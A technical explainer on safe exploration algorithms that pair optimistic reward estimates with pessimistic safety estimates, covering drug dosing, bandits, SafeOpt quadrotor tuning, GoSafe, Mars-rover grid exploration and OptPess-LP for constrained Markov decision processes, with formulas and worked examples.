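# Optimism about goals, pessimism about safety limits: how the rule works and where it fails

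## Optimistic and pessimistic estimates: definitions and a small example

Optimism about goals combined with pessimism about safety limits is a rule for choosing among options whose effects are uncertain. A chooser who follows it assumes that an untried option will do as much good and as much harm as the evidence allows. The chooser rules out any option whose worst case would break a limit on harm, then takes the remaining option with the most promising best case. Machine learning researchers use the rule in programs that learn by trial and error where some errors are dangerous, such as programs that control robots. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020) presents an early version for programs that repeatedly pick one of several options. Similar reasoning appears in language model training and in AI companies' decisions about which models to release.

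A doctor wants to choose the drug dose that helps a patient most without exceeding a maximum level of toxicity. Benefit is the *objective*, the quantity the doctor tries to increase. The maximum toxicity is the *limit*, which technical papers call a constraint. The doctor knows the limit, but not how much a given dose will help this patient or how toxic it will be. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In each round, a patient arrives with test results, and a program picks a dose between 0 and 1. The program then observes one number for benefit, the *reward*, and one for toxicity, the *cost*. Both tend to rise with the dose. For example, a high dose may greatly help a patient with severe inflammation, but it may also do serious harm if that patient has damaged kidneys.

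### Ranges, and whether to believe them

After data from some patients, the program has an estimate of each quantity and a range around it, usually a confidence interval. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the standard definition: a procedure yields 95% confidence intervals if, over many repetitions of the data collection, at least 95% of the intervals contain the true value. The 95% describes the procedure, since any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. In the simplest case, an average $\hat\theta$ of $N$ measurements with a known spread $\sigma$, the 95% interval is $\hat\theta \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so halving its width takes four times as much data.

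The *optimistic estimate* of a quantity is the best value in its range, and the *pessimistic estimate* is the worst. The optimistic estimate of reward and the pessimistic estimate of cost are both the top of their ranges. A program that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost therefore calculates both estimates the same way but uses them differently.

All of this assumes that the ranges are *calibrated*, meaning that they contain the true value as often as their stated confidence implies. Language models have a poor record on this. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several small models of the time to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, with a range for each answer. The models' 99% confidence ranges contained the true value about 65% of the time. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which models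 estimate the size of causal effects from data, shows the same kind of overconfidence. Of the 95% intervals that missed the true effect, 72% had roughly the right centre but were too narrow.

Epstein and colleagues corrected this by measuring how far the truth fell outside the models' ranges on a set of questions they had set aside, then widening every new range by the margin that would have covered the desired share of those questions. Coverage rose to 99%. The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the old ones, and a program deciding whether to try something new often faces questions that don't. Haußmann and colleagues warn that most methods for producing ranges are calibrated only for data like the data they were built on.

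If a reward range is too narrow, the program may overlook a good option. A cost range that is too narrow defeats the purpose of pessimism, because the program may then certify a dangerous option as safe.

Ranges also combine uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from chance. Ignorance about a drug's average toxicity shrinks as more patients provide data, but the variation between patients' reactions, which the doctor cannot predict from the test results, remains. The division between the two depends partly on the model. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a die roll is a matter of chance only for someone who does not track the die's motion in detail. Dragazis and Pacchiano give each source its own safety margin. More data narrows the margin for ignorance, but in their model only a lower dose reduces the margin for chance, because toxicity varies more at higher doses.

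### Why learners go after uncertain rewards

In the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", there is no safety limit and the only goal is reward. The learner is a program that repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's reward. A well-tested approach is called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. In the general form described by *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the learner finds the most favourable environment consistent with the data so far and acts as if it were real. For a list of separate options, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an option can score high because its average is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and that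 either is a good reason to pick it.

Optimism works because trying an option corrects an overestimate of it. Suppose a mediocre option has a wide range, so the top of its range is high. The learner picks it, collects mediocre rewards, and after a few rounds the top of the range falls below that of another option. A learner that judges options by the bottom of their ranges doesn't correct its underestimates in this way, because it avoids the poorly known options and never gets the data that would raise its estimates of them.

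The argument holds only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. Trying a dose does correct an overoptimistic belief about its toxicity, but only by poisoning the patient. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can make up for any error later. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In their example, "Heaven or Hell", a learner faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no available evidence shows which is which. An optimistic learner tries one and may discover that it chose wrongly only when it can no longer switch, while a learner that tries neither gives up the chance of permanent high reward.

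No way of interpreting the ranges solves this problem, because they contain no useful information. The learner needs another source of information, such as prior knowledge or outside help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, a learner with access to a mentor either constantly asks for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The rule that combines optimism with pessimism relies mostly on prior knowledge.

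### The asymmetric rule

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give a setup that applies to most other settings. The prior knowledge is a *safe baseline*, an option or policy that the learner knows from the start to respect the limit $\tau$, such as a company's present practice. Without one, the learner could not be sure of obeying the limit even in the first round. If the baseline's cost is $c_0$, the *slack* is $\tau - c_0$.

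In round $t$, let $\overline{R}_t(x)$ be the optimistic estimate of the reward of option $x$, and $\overline{C}_t(x)$ the pessimistic estimate of its cost. The *safe set* $S_t$ contains every option that the present evidence certifies as within the limit, and the *asymmetric rule* picks the most promising member of it:

$$S_t = \{x : \overline{C}_t(x) \le \tau\}, \qquad x_t = \arg\max_{x \in S_t} \overline{R}_t(x).$$

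The rule first removes every option whose worst-case cost is over the limit, then uses reward to choose among the rest. An option whose worst case is slightly over the limit is therefore excluded no matter how much good it might do, which is one reason to ask whether the rule is rational. Because the safe set depends on the evidence available, it can exclude options that are in fact harmless, and it usually does so early on. More options can enter as data narrow the cost ranges.

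Researchers score such a learner by its *regret*, the reward it loses over the whole learning period compared with always using the best option that truly respects the limit. If $x_t^*$ is that option and $r$ the true average reward, then over $T$ rounds

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, r(x_t^*) - r(x_t) \,\big].$$

The comparison is fair in that it does not penalize the learner for missing rewards that only a forbidden option could give. It still counts against the learner every round in which it avoided a good, safe option out of caution.

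### Three options and a limit of 10

Suppose the limit on risk is 10 and there are three options.

| Option | Reward | Reward range | Risk | Risk range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ± 1 | 4 to 6 | 4 ± 1 | 3 to 5 |
| B | 7 ± 4 | 3 to 11 | 8 ± 1.5 | 6.5 to 9.5 |
| C | 9 ± 4 | 5 to 13 | 8 ± 4 | 4 to 12 |

Someone who uses the middle estimates sees risks of 4, 8 and 8, all under the limit, and chooses C for its reward of 9. Someone optimistic about both reward and risk also chooses C, because its reward might be as high as 13 and its risk as low as 4. But C's risk might equally be 12, so someone pessimistic about both excludes it, then chooses A because its worst reward is 4 and B's is 3. Someone following the asymmetric rule also excludes C, but chooses B because its best reward is 11 and A's is 6.

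B and C have the same middle estimate of risk, but they differ in how much the chooser knows about each. If C's stated range were too narrow, say 8 ± 1.5 when the evidence supported 8 ± 4, C would pass the filter and the asymmetric rule would choose it.

The reason to prefer B to A shows up over time. Suppose that C does break the limit, that A's true reward is 5, and that B's is 10. The pessimist stays with A and loses 5 per round, or 500 over a hundred rounds. If A's results carry no information about B, the pessimist never has a reason to switch, so the loss can grow indefinitely. Now suppose instead that B's true reward is only 3.5. The asymmetric rule starts with B and loses 1.5 per round. Once the learner has four times as much data on B as it began with, B's range is half as wide, perhaps 3.5 ± 2. The top of that range is 5.5, below A's 6, so the learner switches to A and the loss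 stops growing.

### Loophole and paralysis

The example assumes that "risk" measures the harm people care about and that the learner can get the data it needs, but either assumption can be wrong.

A *loophole* is a harmful option that still satisfies the limit as written or as measured. Limits on averages often create loopholes. For example, a dose can keep average toxicity under the limit and still push a fair number of individual patients over it. When Dragazis and Pacchiano tested a program that limited only the expected cost, single outcomes exceeded the limit in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the limit, compared with 0.02% when the program limited each outcome. Checking only one step at a time can also create a loophole. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) describe a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick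 wall. Even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action left, although every earlier action may have passed a check on its immediate effects. Because the rule searches the safe set for the highest reward, it will find a loophole that increases the reward. More data of the same kind does not close the loophole, because it only makes the learner surer about the wrong quantity.

*Paralysis* is a state in which caution stops the learner from gathering the evidence that would allow it to act. If option C's true risk is 8, it is acceptable, but the learner is not allowed to try it until its range narrows. If the options are unrelated, only trying C can narrow that range. Pacchiano and colleagues note that for unrelated options the problem has no solution when every choice must respect the limit with high probability, because trying the baseline gives no information about the other options.

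They solve this by requiring that the learner can blend the baseline with any other option, as one can give a fraction of a dose. Suppose A is the baseline, its risk is exactly 4, and risks mix in proportion. A blend with a share $\gamma$ of C then has a worst-case risk of $4(1-\gamma) + 12\gamma$, which reaches 10 at $\gamma = 0.75$. The learner can start at that share, learn about C's risk from the blend, and raise the share as the worst case falls. With a baseline risk of 9, the slack is 1 instead of 6 and the largest permissible share is one third. Any signal about C is then a third as strong, so the learner needs about nine times as many observations as it would if it tried C directly. At a share of 0.75 it needs fewer than twice as many. The regret bound that Pacchiano and colleagues prove grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero,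 but the slack appears in the denominator, so the bound is also larger when the slack is small.

Blending works because the results of permitted choices carry information about C's risk, but in some problems they carry none. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions, where every observation in the first is a fair coin flip and every observation in the second reveals the same hidden bit. A learner confined to the first region can collect data forever without learning anything about the bit. If a fraction $\eta$ of the data comes from the second region, the learner needs on the order of $1/\eta$ observations before its uncertainty falls much. A safe set can confine a learner in the same way. In the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, a dose of zero is always safe, but the program discards zero-dose rounds when it updates its estimates,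 because a patient who receives no drug provides no information about its effects.

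## Tuning a quadrotor without crashing it: the SafeOpt algorithm

A quadrotor is a small drone with four rotors. Its controller, the software that holds it in position, has numerical settings that determine how sharply the drone reacts when it drifts off course. Engineers usually tune these settings by hand on the real machine, where a bad choice can cause a crash. The SafeOpt algorithm tunes them automatically and tries only settings it can certify as safe. Yanan Sui and three co-authors published it in 2015, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt would get stuck if the settings were unrelated, but similar settings give similar results, so a flight with one setting also provides information about its neighbours.

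Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) gave the first demonstration of SafeOpt on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two settings of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0: how strongly it corrects position errors and how strongly it damps its own speed. In each trial the drone had to move one metre and was scored over five seconds, with lower scores for greater distance from the target, speed, tilt and command size. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 pairs of settings, including some that the researchers knew would crash the drone. It started from a pair that kept the drone stable but made it fly badly.

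The limit was a minimum score, which the researchers set slightly below the score of the starting pair because a minimum equal to that score would have left no room to try anything else. None of the 30 trials scored below the minimum, and by the end the program had found settings that let the drone move quickly and smoothly to its new position. The researchers show the improvement as flight paths and give no percentage. A standard optimizer without a safety limit would have started with the pair whose score was most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

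### How SafeOpt picks the next trial

SafeOpt predicts scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the scores of all possible settings as correlated random variables. The user chooses a function, the kernel, that fixes how quickly the correlation fades as settings grow further apart. For each pair of settings $a$, the model then gives a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, which is small near past trials and larger far from them. Before trial $n$, the bottom and top of the range are

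$$l_n(a) = \mu_{n-1}(a) - \beta\,\sigma_{n-1}(a), \qquad u_n(a) = \mu_{n-1}(a) + \beta\,\sigma_{n-1}(a).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the width of the range, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2. A high score is good for both performance and safety here, so the pessimistic estimate is the bottom of the range. SafeOpt uses the bottom to decide whether a setting is safe and the top to decide whether it is promising. Each round has four steps:

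1. The program computes the safe set, $S_n = \{a : l_n(a) \ge J_{\min}\}$, where $J_{\min}$ is the minimum score.
2. Within the safe set it finds the *possible maximisers*, the settings that might still turn out to be the best. These are the ones whose optimistic score is at least as high as the highest pessimistic score of any setting.
3. It also finds the *expanders*. For each safe setting, it supposes that a trial there returned the optimistic score and recalculates the ranges. If any new setting would then enter the safe set, the setting under test is an expander.
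4. From the possible maximisers and expanders together, it tries the setting with the widest range, $u_n(a) - l_n(a)$, and updates the model with the result.

SafeOpt uses optimism to guide its trials, but when the user stops the program, its last step is to return the safe setting with the highest pessimistic score. The asymmetric rule would instead try the safe setting with the highest optimistic score. On the quadrotor, the first few trials stayed close to the starting pair. Later ones spread out thinly to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best settings.

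### The best setting within safe reach

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several limits separate from the objective and proved a guarantee for it. Let $f(a)$ be performance and $g(a)$ the safety margin, which must not fall below zero. The proof assumes a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which either quantity can change as the settings change. If the program knows the margin at a safe setting $a'$ to within $\epsilon$, it can certify every setting $a$ for which

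$$g(a') - \epsilon - L\,\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0.$$

Suppose $L$ is 2 and $\epsilon$ is 1. A starting setting with a margin of 5 certifies every setting within a distance of 2. If a setting at the edge of that region has a margin of 3, it certifies settings up to 1 further out. Expansion in any direction ends where the margin falls to 1. Repeating the step from the starting set $S_0$ until nothing new qualifies gives the reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$.

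The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial respects every limit and, after a finite number of trials $n^*$, the recommended setting $\hat a_n$ satisfies

$$f(\hat a_n) \ge \max_{a \in \bar R_\epsilon(S_0)} f(a) - \epsilon.$$

The theorem compares SafeOpt's result only with the best setting in the reachable set, so SafeOpt can satisfy the theorem and still miss a much better safe setting elsewhere. The theorem also bounds the number of trials, not the regret accumulated during them. Halving $\epsilon$ at least quadruples this bound.

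The guarantee covers only the limits the user specifies. In a follow-up experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a different controller and a score that measured only how closely the drone followed its target position, again with a minimum score as the only limit. Settings that made the drone react very aggressively scored well, so the program classified them as safe. But these settings also amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then limited the drone's rotation to 0.5 radians per second. With this limit, the program stopped expanding its set of safe settings before any violation, and it still improved performance by choosing settings with more damping.

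In a further test, the drone flew circles with a radius of one metre. The researchers raised its speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second, using data from slower flights to certify settings as safe for faster ones. The drone stayed within its limits.

### Collecting data about the limit

The asymmetric rule on its own can leave the safe set too small. Suppose a controller has one setting and the program has certified the values from 0 to 3. Performance is 6 at a setting of 2, drops to 4 at 3, and rises to 10 at 5. Once the program has learned that 3 cannot beat 2, the rule chooses 2 every time. Those trials provide almost no information about whether 4 is safe, so the program never gets to 5. SafeOpt would test 3 because it is an expander, even though it cannot be the best setting. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, make the general point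 that a safe learner must explore areas that provide information about safety, even where the best setting is unlikely to be.

StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), expands the safe set in a separate first phase. During this phase it tests only expanders, always choosing the one with the widest range. Once expansion is complete to a chosen accuracy, it follows the asymmetric rule exactly. Separating the phases helps when safety and reward have different units, such as temperature and gripping force, because SafeOpt has to compare the widths of their ranges. In simulations, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

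Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose patterns of electrical stimulation for a tetraplegic patient's spinal cord, aiming to improve the patient's grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the program chose no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials its choices worked better than the physicians' best one. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region by some point between trials 300 and 400, so finding the safety limit took more than half of the experiment. The experiment had only one patient, and the method assumes that the patient's response to stimulation doesn't change during the trials.

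Bottero and colleagues choose each trial by calculating how much a measurement at a safe setting $x$ would reduce uncertainty about whether another setting $z$ is safe. Their program searches over both $x$ and $z$ and tries the $x$ from the most informative pair. This is more direct than looking for wide ranges, which are an imperfect sign that a trial will be informative. Where measurements are very noisy, for instance, ranges can stay wide even though each trial provides little information. They proved that their method also expands the safe set as far as a learner can hope to go safely, without a separate Lipschitz constant.

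### Crossing an unsafe gap

SafeOpt cannot reach a better region if a band of unsafe settings separates it from the starting region, whichever expanders it chooses, because it would have to certify settings in the band as safe to get across. SafeOpt ignores the fact that a robot usually takes time to fail, which gives someone watching a chance to intervene. GoSafe, which Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) developed, uses this fact to get past the band.

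GoSafe begins with ordinary SafeOpt trials. It then runs safe controllers from different starting conditions to find which states each controller can recover from. With these controllers as backups, it tries settings from anywhere in the search space, including ones it has not certified as safe. If the robot approaches the edge of the region from which a backup can recover, the program switches to that backup. If the trial ends without switching, the program adds the new setting to the safe set and can expand the set from there.

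Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm must keep upright. After 20 SafeOpt trials and 100 trials to learn about recovery, the program searched more widely. It had to interrupt most of these trials, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. A standard optimizer that tolerates failures found a similar controller after only 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and 18 trials with 7 failures in another.

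GoSafe also assumes that the program can monitor the robot's state and intervene in time. A doctor can't intervene after giving an injection that has no antidote. To guarantee finding the best controller overall, GoSafe also requires that this controller keep the robot inside the region where backups work. Otherwise the program interrupts every trial of that controller.

### Explorers that cannot get back

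Each quadrotor trial could start from the same conditions, but a rover on Mars has to continue from wherever its last move left it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, studied this problem on grid worlds, which are maps of up to 50 by 100 squares in their experiments, and also included a test on Martian terrain. Standard exploration algorithms give a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, and the proofs that they explore well assume the learner can get from any place to any other.

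This assumption fails for a vehicle that can drop down a ledge but not climb back up. The unvisited squares at the bottom of a pit earn a bonus, so the vehicle drives in and can never visit the rest of the map. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to skiing into a valley with no lift.

They call an exploration policy safe at level $\delta$ if, when someone recalls the vehicle, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least $\delta$. The same return policy has to work across all the maps that the evidence leaves open. For example, if the evidence doesn't show whether the way home is to the left or the right, a way home exists on either map, but the vehicle may still take the wrong turn. Checking whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, so they impose a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. Their cautious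 explorer still explored better than the standard ones. When mistakes are permanent, caution can help a learner collect more evidence.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, combine the need to return with SafeOpt's way of expanding the safe set. Their program keeps a pessimistic set of places it has certified and an optimistic set of places that might be safe. It travels only within the pessimistic set, aiming for places from which one step leads into the uncertified part of the optimistic set. A place enters the pessimistic set only if the rover can reach it and return from it safely. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain data, the program committed no safety violations and found nearly three times as many safe places as an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes. It requires advance knowledge of where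 each move leads and how quickly safety can change from place to place.

### When the ranges are wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the true function stays inside the ranges. To ensure this with probability $1-\delta$ over a whole run, a standard formula sets their width to

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

Here $R$ describes the noise, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ measurements could provide. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's *norm*, which measures how irregular the function is by the standard of the chosen kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4, because the formula's ranges were often too wide to be useful. The quadrotor flights used 2, so the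 theorem did not cover them. The flights never broke the safety limit, but that is weak evidence by itself. If each trial had an independent 5% chance of breaking the limit, 30 trials in a row would still all stay within it about one time in five.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function whose norm they knew. When they used a formula, they used a tighter version of the one above, with an allowed failure rate of 1%.

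| How the program set its ranges | Runs that broke the limit, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant $\beta = 2$ | 2,862 |
| Formula, with the norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the correct norm | 0 |

These runs all used one function, and the size of the problem varies between functions. In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues generated 10,000 data sets for each of 100 random functions. With the constant 2, the ranges missed part of the true function in an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions. A user with a new machine cannot safely find out whether the constant suits it, because tuning $\beta$ by trial and error requires the kind of failures that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent.

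Choosing a very large $B$ to be on the safe side can make the ranges so wide that no new setting qualifies as safe, and the program gets stuck. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that engineers currently have no way to derive a valid $B$ from what they normally know about a machine. As long as safety depends on that number, they argue, nobody can ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice.

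Their alternative, LoSBO, leaves the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After measuring a score $y$ at setting $x$, the program certifies a new setting $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error, $d$ the distance between the settings and $h$ the minimum score. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among certified settings, but a badly calibrated one can now only waste trials. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is safe with certainty. In exchange, Fiedler and colleagues gave up SafeOpt's proof that the program eventually explores the whole reachable region, although LoSBO explored well in their simulations.

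Researchers disagree about whether $L$ is easier to know than $B$. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed $L$ from their practical version of SafeOpt because a wrong value leads to unsafe trials or too much caution, and they found a kernel more intuitive to specify. Fiedler and colleagues reply that $L$ is a limit on how steep the function can be, which an engineer can often work out from physics or a detailed simulation. They have the better argument where such knowledge exists. They also point out that estimating $L$ from trials on the machine itself does not solve the problem, because those trials already have to be safe.

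Later methods based on SafeOpt handle a wider range of problems, but many still need the same kind of prior knowledge. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) adapts the method to groups of machines and assumes a known bound on the norm. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives ranges for more general kinds of measurement noise. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes $\beta$ as a parameter that controls the desired confidence level. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) constructs the ranges differently and proves safety for each iteration. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) still describes the theoretical ranges as often too conservative and dependent on the right kernel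 and a known or estimated bound on the norm.

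## Learning under a cost limit: OptPess-LP and DOPE

SafeOpt gives each trial of a controller a single score. In many tasks, a program instead makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what it can do next. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a wireless base station streaming media to a device whose buffer holds up to 20 packets. In each of ten steps, the station picks either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. The objective is to keep the buffer from running empty, with a limit of five uses of the fast service on average over the ten steps.

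Researchers model such a task as a *constrained Markov decision process*. It has states (here the 21 possible buffer levels), actions (the two services) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Every step brings a reward and a cost, each between 0 and 1. An episode lasts $H$ steps. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. If $V^\pi(r,P)$ is the expected total reward of an episode under transition probabilities $P$, and $V^\pi(c,P)$ the expected total cost, the problem is

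$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(c,P) \le \tau.$$

A program that knew $r$, $c$ and $P$ could solve this by linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum under limits on other weighted sums. It would choose how often to visit each state and take each action there, because total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies. The best policy often must choose some actions at random. If always using the fast service would exceed the limit and always using the slow one would stay below it, a random mixture of the two can meet the limit exactly.

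A learner knows none of the three quantities at the start, and it still has to respect the limit in every episode.

### How OptPess-LP chooses a policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, gave the first algorithm that learns the transition probabilities, never breaks the limit (with high probability) and still has an average regret that tends to zero. They named it OptPess-LP, for optimism, pessimism and linear programming. The user supplies a safe baseline $\pi_0$ and its expected cost $c_0$, which must be below $\tau$. Each episode has four steps:

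1. For each state and action, the program averages the rewards and costs it has seen and counts which states followed. It also computes a radius $\beta$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ visits.
2. It adds a bonus to the average reward $\hat r$ and a penalty to the average cost $\hat c$. With $S$ states,
$$\bar r = \hat r + \alpha_r\,\beta, \qquad \bar c = \hat c + (1+SH)\,\beta.$$
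3. It calculates the baseline's cost using $\bar c$. If the result is at least $(\tau+c_0)/2$, halfway between the baseline's true cost and the limit, it runs the baseline for this episode.
4. Otherwise it applies the asymmetric rule to whole policies, with $\bar r$ and $\bar c$ as the estimates, and runs the policy that linear programming finds.

The 1 in the penalty covers errors in the average cost. The $SH$ covers errors in the transition probabilities, since the program may be wrong about the chance of reaching each of the $S$ next states, and landing in the wrong one can add at most $H$ to the episode's cost. These ranges come from counting visits, so users don't have to guess how smooth the cost function is, as they do with SafeOpt. But a visit to one state provides no information about any other.

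In step 3 the program relies on prior knowledge because its own estimates are at first too wide to certify even the baseline as safe. Running the baseline narrows the range for its cost, and eventually policies close to it enter the safe set, but this can take a long time. With 5 states, 5 steps and a slack of 1, the penalty coefficient is $1+25=26$, and the penalties over an episode must add up to less than half the slack. If the baseline passes through the same five states with the same actions every time and its measured cost is accurate, the penalties after $k$ episodes add up to at least $5 \times 26/\sqrt{k}$, which falls below 0.5 only after 67,600 episodes. With a slack of 0.1 it takes 6.76 million. This calculation leaves out a logarithmic factor that makes both numbers larger.

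### Why a small slack requires a large bonus

The usual proof that optimism works assumes that the learner can always choose the best policy. The learner picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the best policy's true value. Its regret in that episode is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimated the policy it chose, and that amount shrinks as it collects data.

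This argument fails when the learner is pessimistic about cost. The best policy often has a cost equal to the limit $\tau$, so any added penalty raises its pessimistic cost above $\tau$ and excludes the policy from the safe set. The learner then cannot choose it, and the optimistic reward estimate for the policy it does choose may be lower than the best policy's true reward.

Liu and colleagues repair the proof with a mixture. Imagine a coin toss before the episode that selects the best policy with probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise. The program never has to find this mixture, which only has to be in the safe set. Bura and colleagues give a cleaner version of the calculation, and it becomes simpler still if one ignores the penalty on the baseline. Let $u$ be the penalty on the best policy. The mixture is in the safe set if

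$$(1-\gamma)\,c_0 + \gamma\,(\tau + u) \le \tau, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad \gamma \le \frac{\tau - c_0}{\tau - c_0 + u}.$$

Mixing in the baseline gives up at most $(1-\gamma)H$ of reward. If the reward bonus is $b$ times the cost penalty, the mixture receives a bonus of at least $b\gamma u$. The bonus makes up for the lost reward if $b\gamma u \ge (1-\gamma)H$. With the largest permitted $\gamma$, the unknown $u$ cancels and the condition becomes

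$$b \ge \frac{H}{\tau - c_0}.$$

For example, if $H$ is 5 and $u$ is 3, a slack of 1 makes the best policy's share of the mixture a quarter. The mixture then loses up to 3.75 of reward, which a $b$ of 5 exactly offsets. With a slack of 0.1, the share is about 3%, so the mixture loses more reward and collects less bonus from the uncertain policy, and $b$ must be 50 to offset the loss.

The bonus factor in OptPess-LP has the same form, with a larger constant:

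$$\alpha_r = 1 + SH + \frac{4H(1+SH)}{\tau - c_0}.$$

For 5 states and 5 steps, this is $26 + 520 = 546$ with a slack of 1, and $26 + 5{,}200 = 5{,}226$ with a slack of 0.1. The true reward of a step is never more than 1, but the bonus for an action stays above 1 until the program has tried it in that state and step about 298,000 times in the first case and 27 million times in the second, again ignoring the logarithmic factor. For most of that time, the program hardly responds to the rewards it has measured and explores whatever is most uncertain within the safe set.

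This behaviour is useful because it draws OptPess-LP towards poorly known actions near the edge. SafeOpt needs expanders to enlarge its safe set, but OptPess-LP has no separate step for this because its enlarged bonus already makes those actions attractive.

### Zero violation, or a bounded total

OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta published in 2020, is optimistic about both reward and cost. It tries any policy that might be within the limit and drops it once the data show otherwise. The table gives the bounds from Liu and colleagues' comparison, for $K$ episodes with $A$ actions. It leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with $K$.

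| Algorithm | Starts with a known safe policy | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | No | $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
| OptPess-LP | Yes | $\dfrac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | 0 |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | No | $\dfrac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | Below a constant |

OptCMDP's average violation per episode tends to zero, but the bound on its total violation keeps growing. OptPess-LP removes the violations, but its regret bound is $H/(\tau-c_0)$ times larger. In the example with 5 steps, that factor is 5 when the slack $\tau-c_0$ is 1 and 50 when it is 0.1.

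OptPess-PrimalDual is for a user who knows that some policy has an expected cost of $c_0$ but doesn't know which policy. The algorithm multiplies cost by a penalty weight and runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward after subtracting the penalty. If the policy's estimated cost plus a safety margin $\varepsilon_k$ is above the limit, the weight goes up for the next episode, and if it is below the limit, the weight goes down. The cost estimate is optimistic, so all the pessimism is in the margin, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Avoiding linear programming also reduces the computation in each episode.

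Liu and colleagues prove that the total violation stays below a constant, however long the program runs, but the constant can be very large. With 5 states, 5 steps, 2 actions and a slack of 1, their formula keeps the margin above half the slack for more than 15 million episodes. The bound allows large violations throughout that period.

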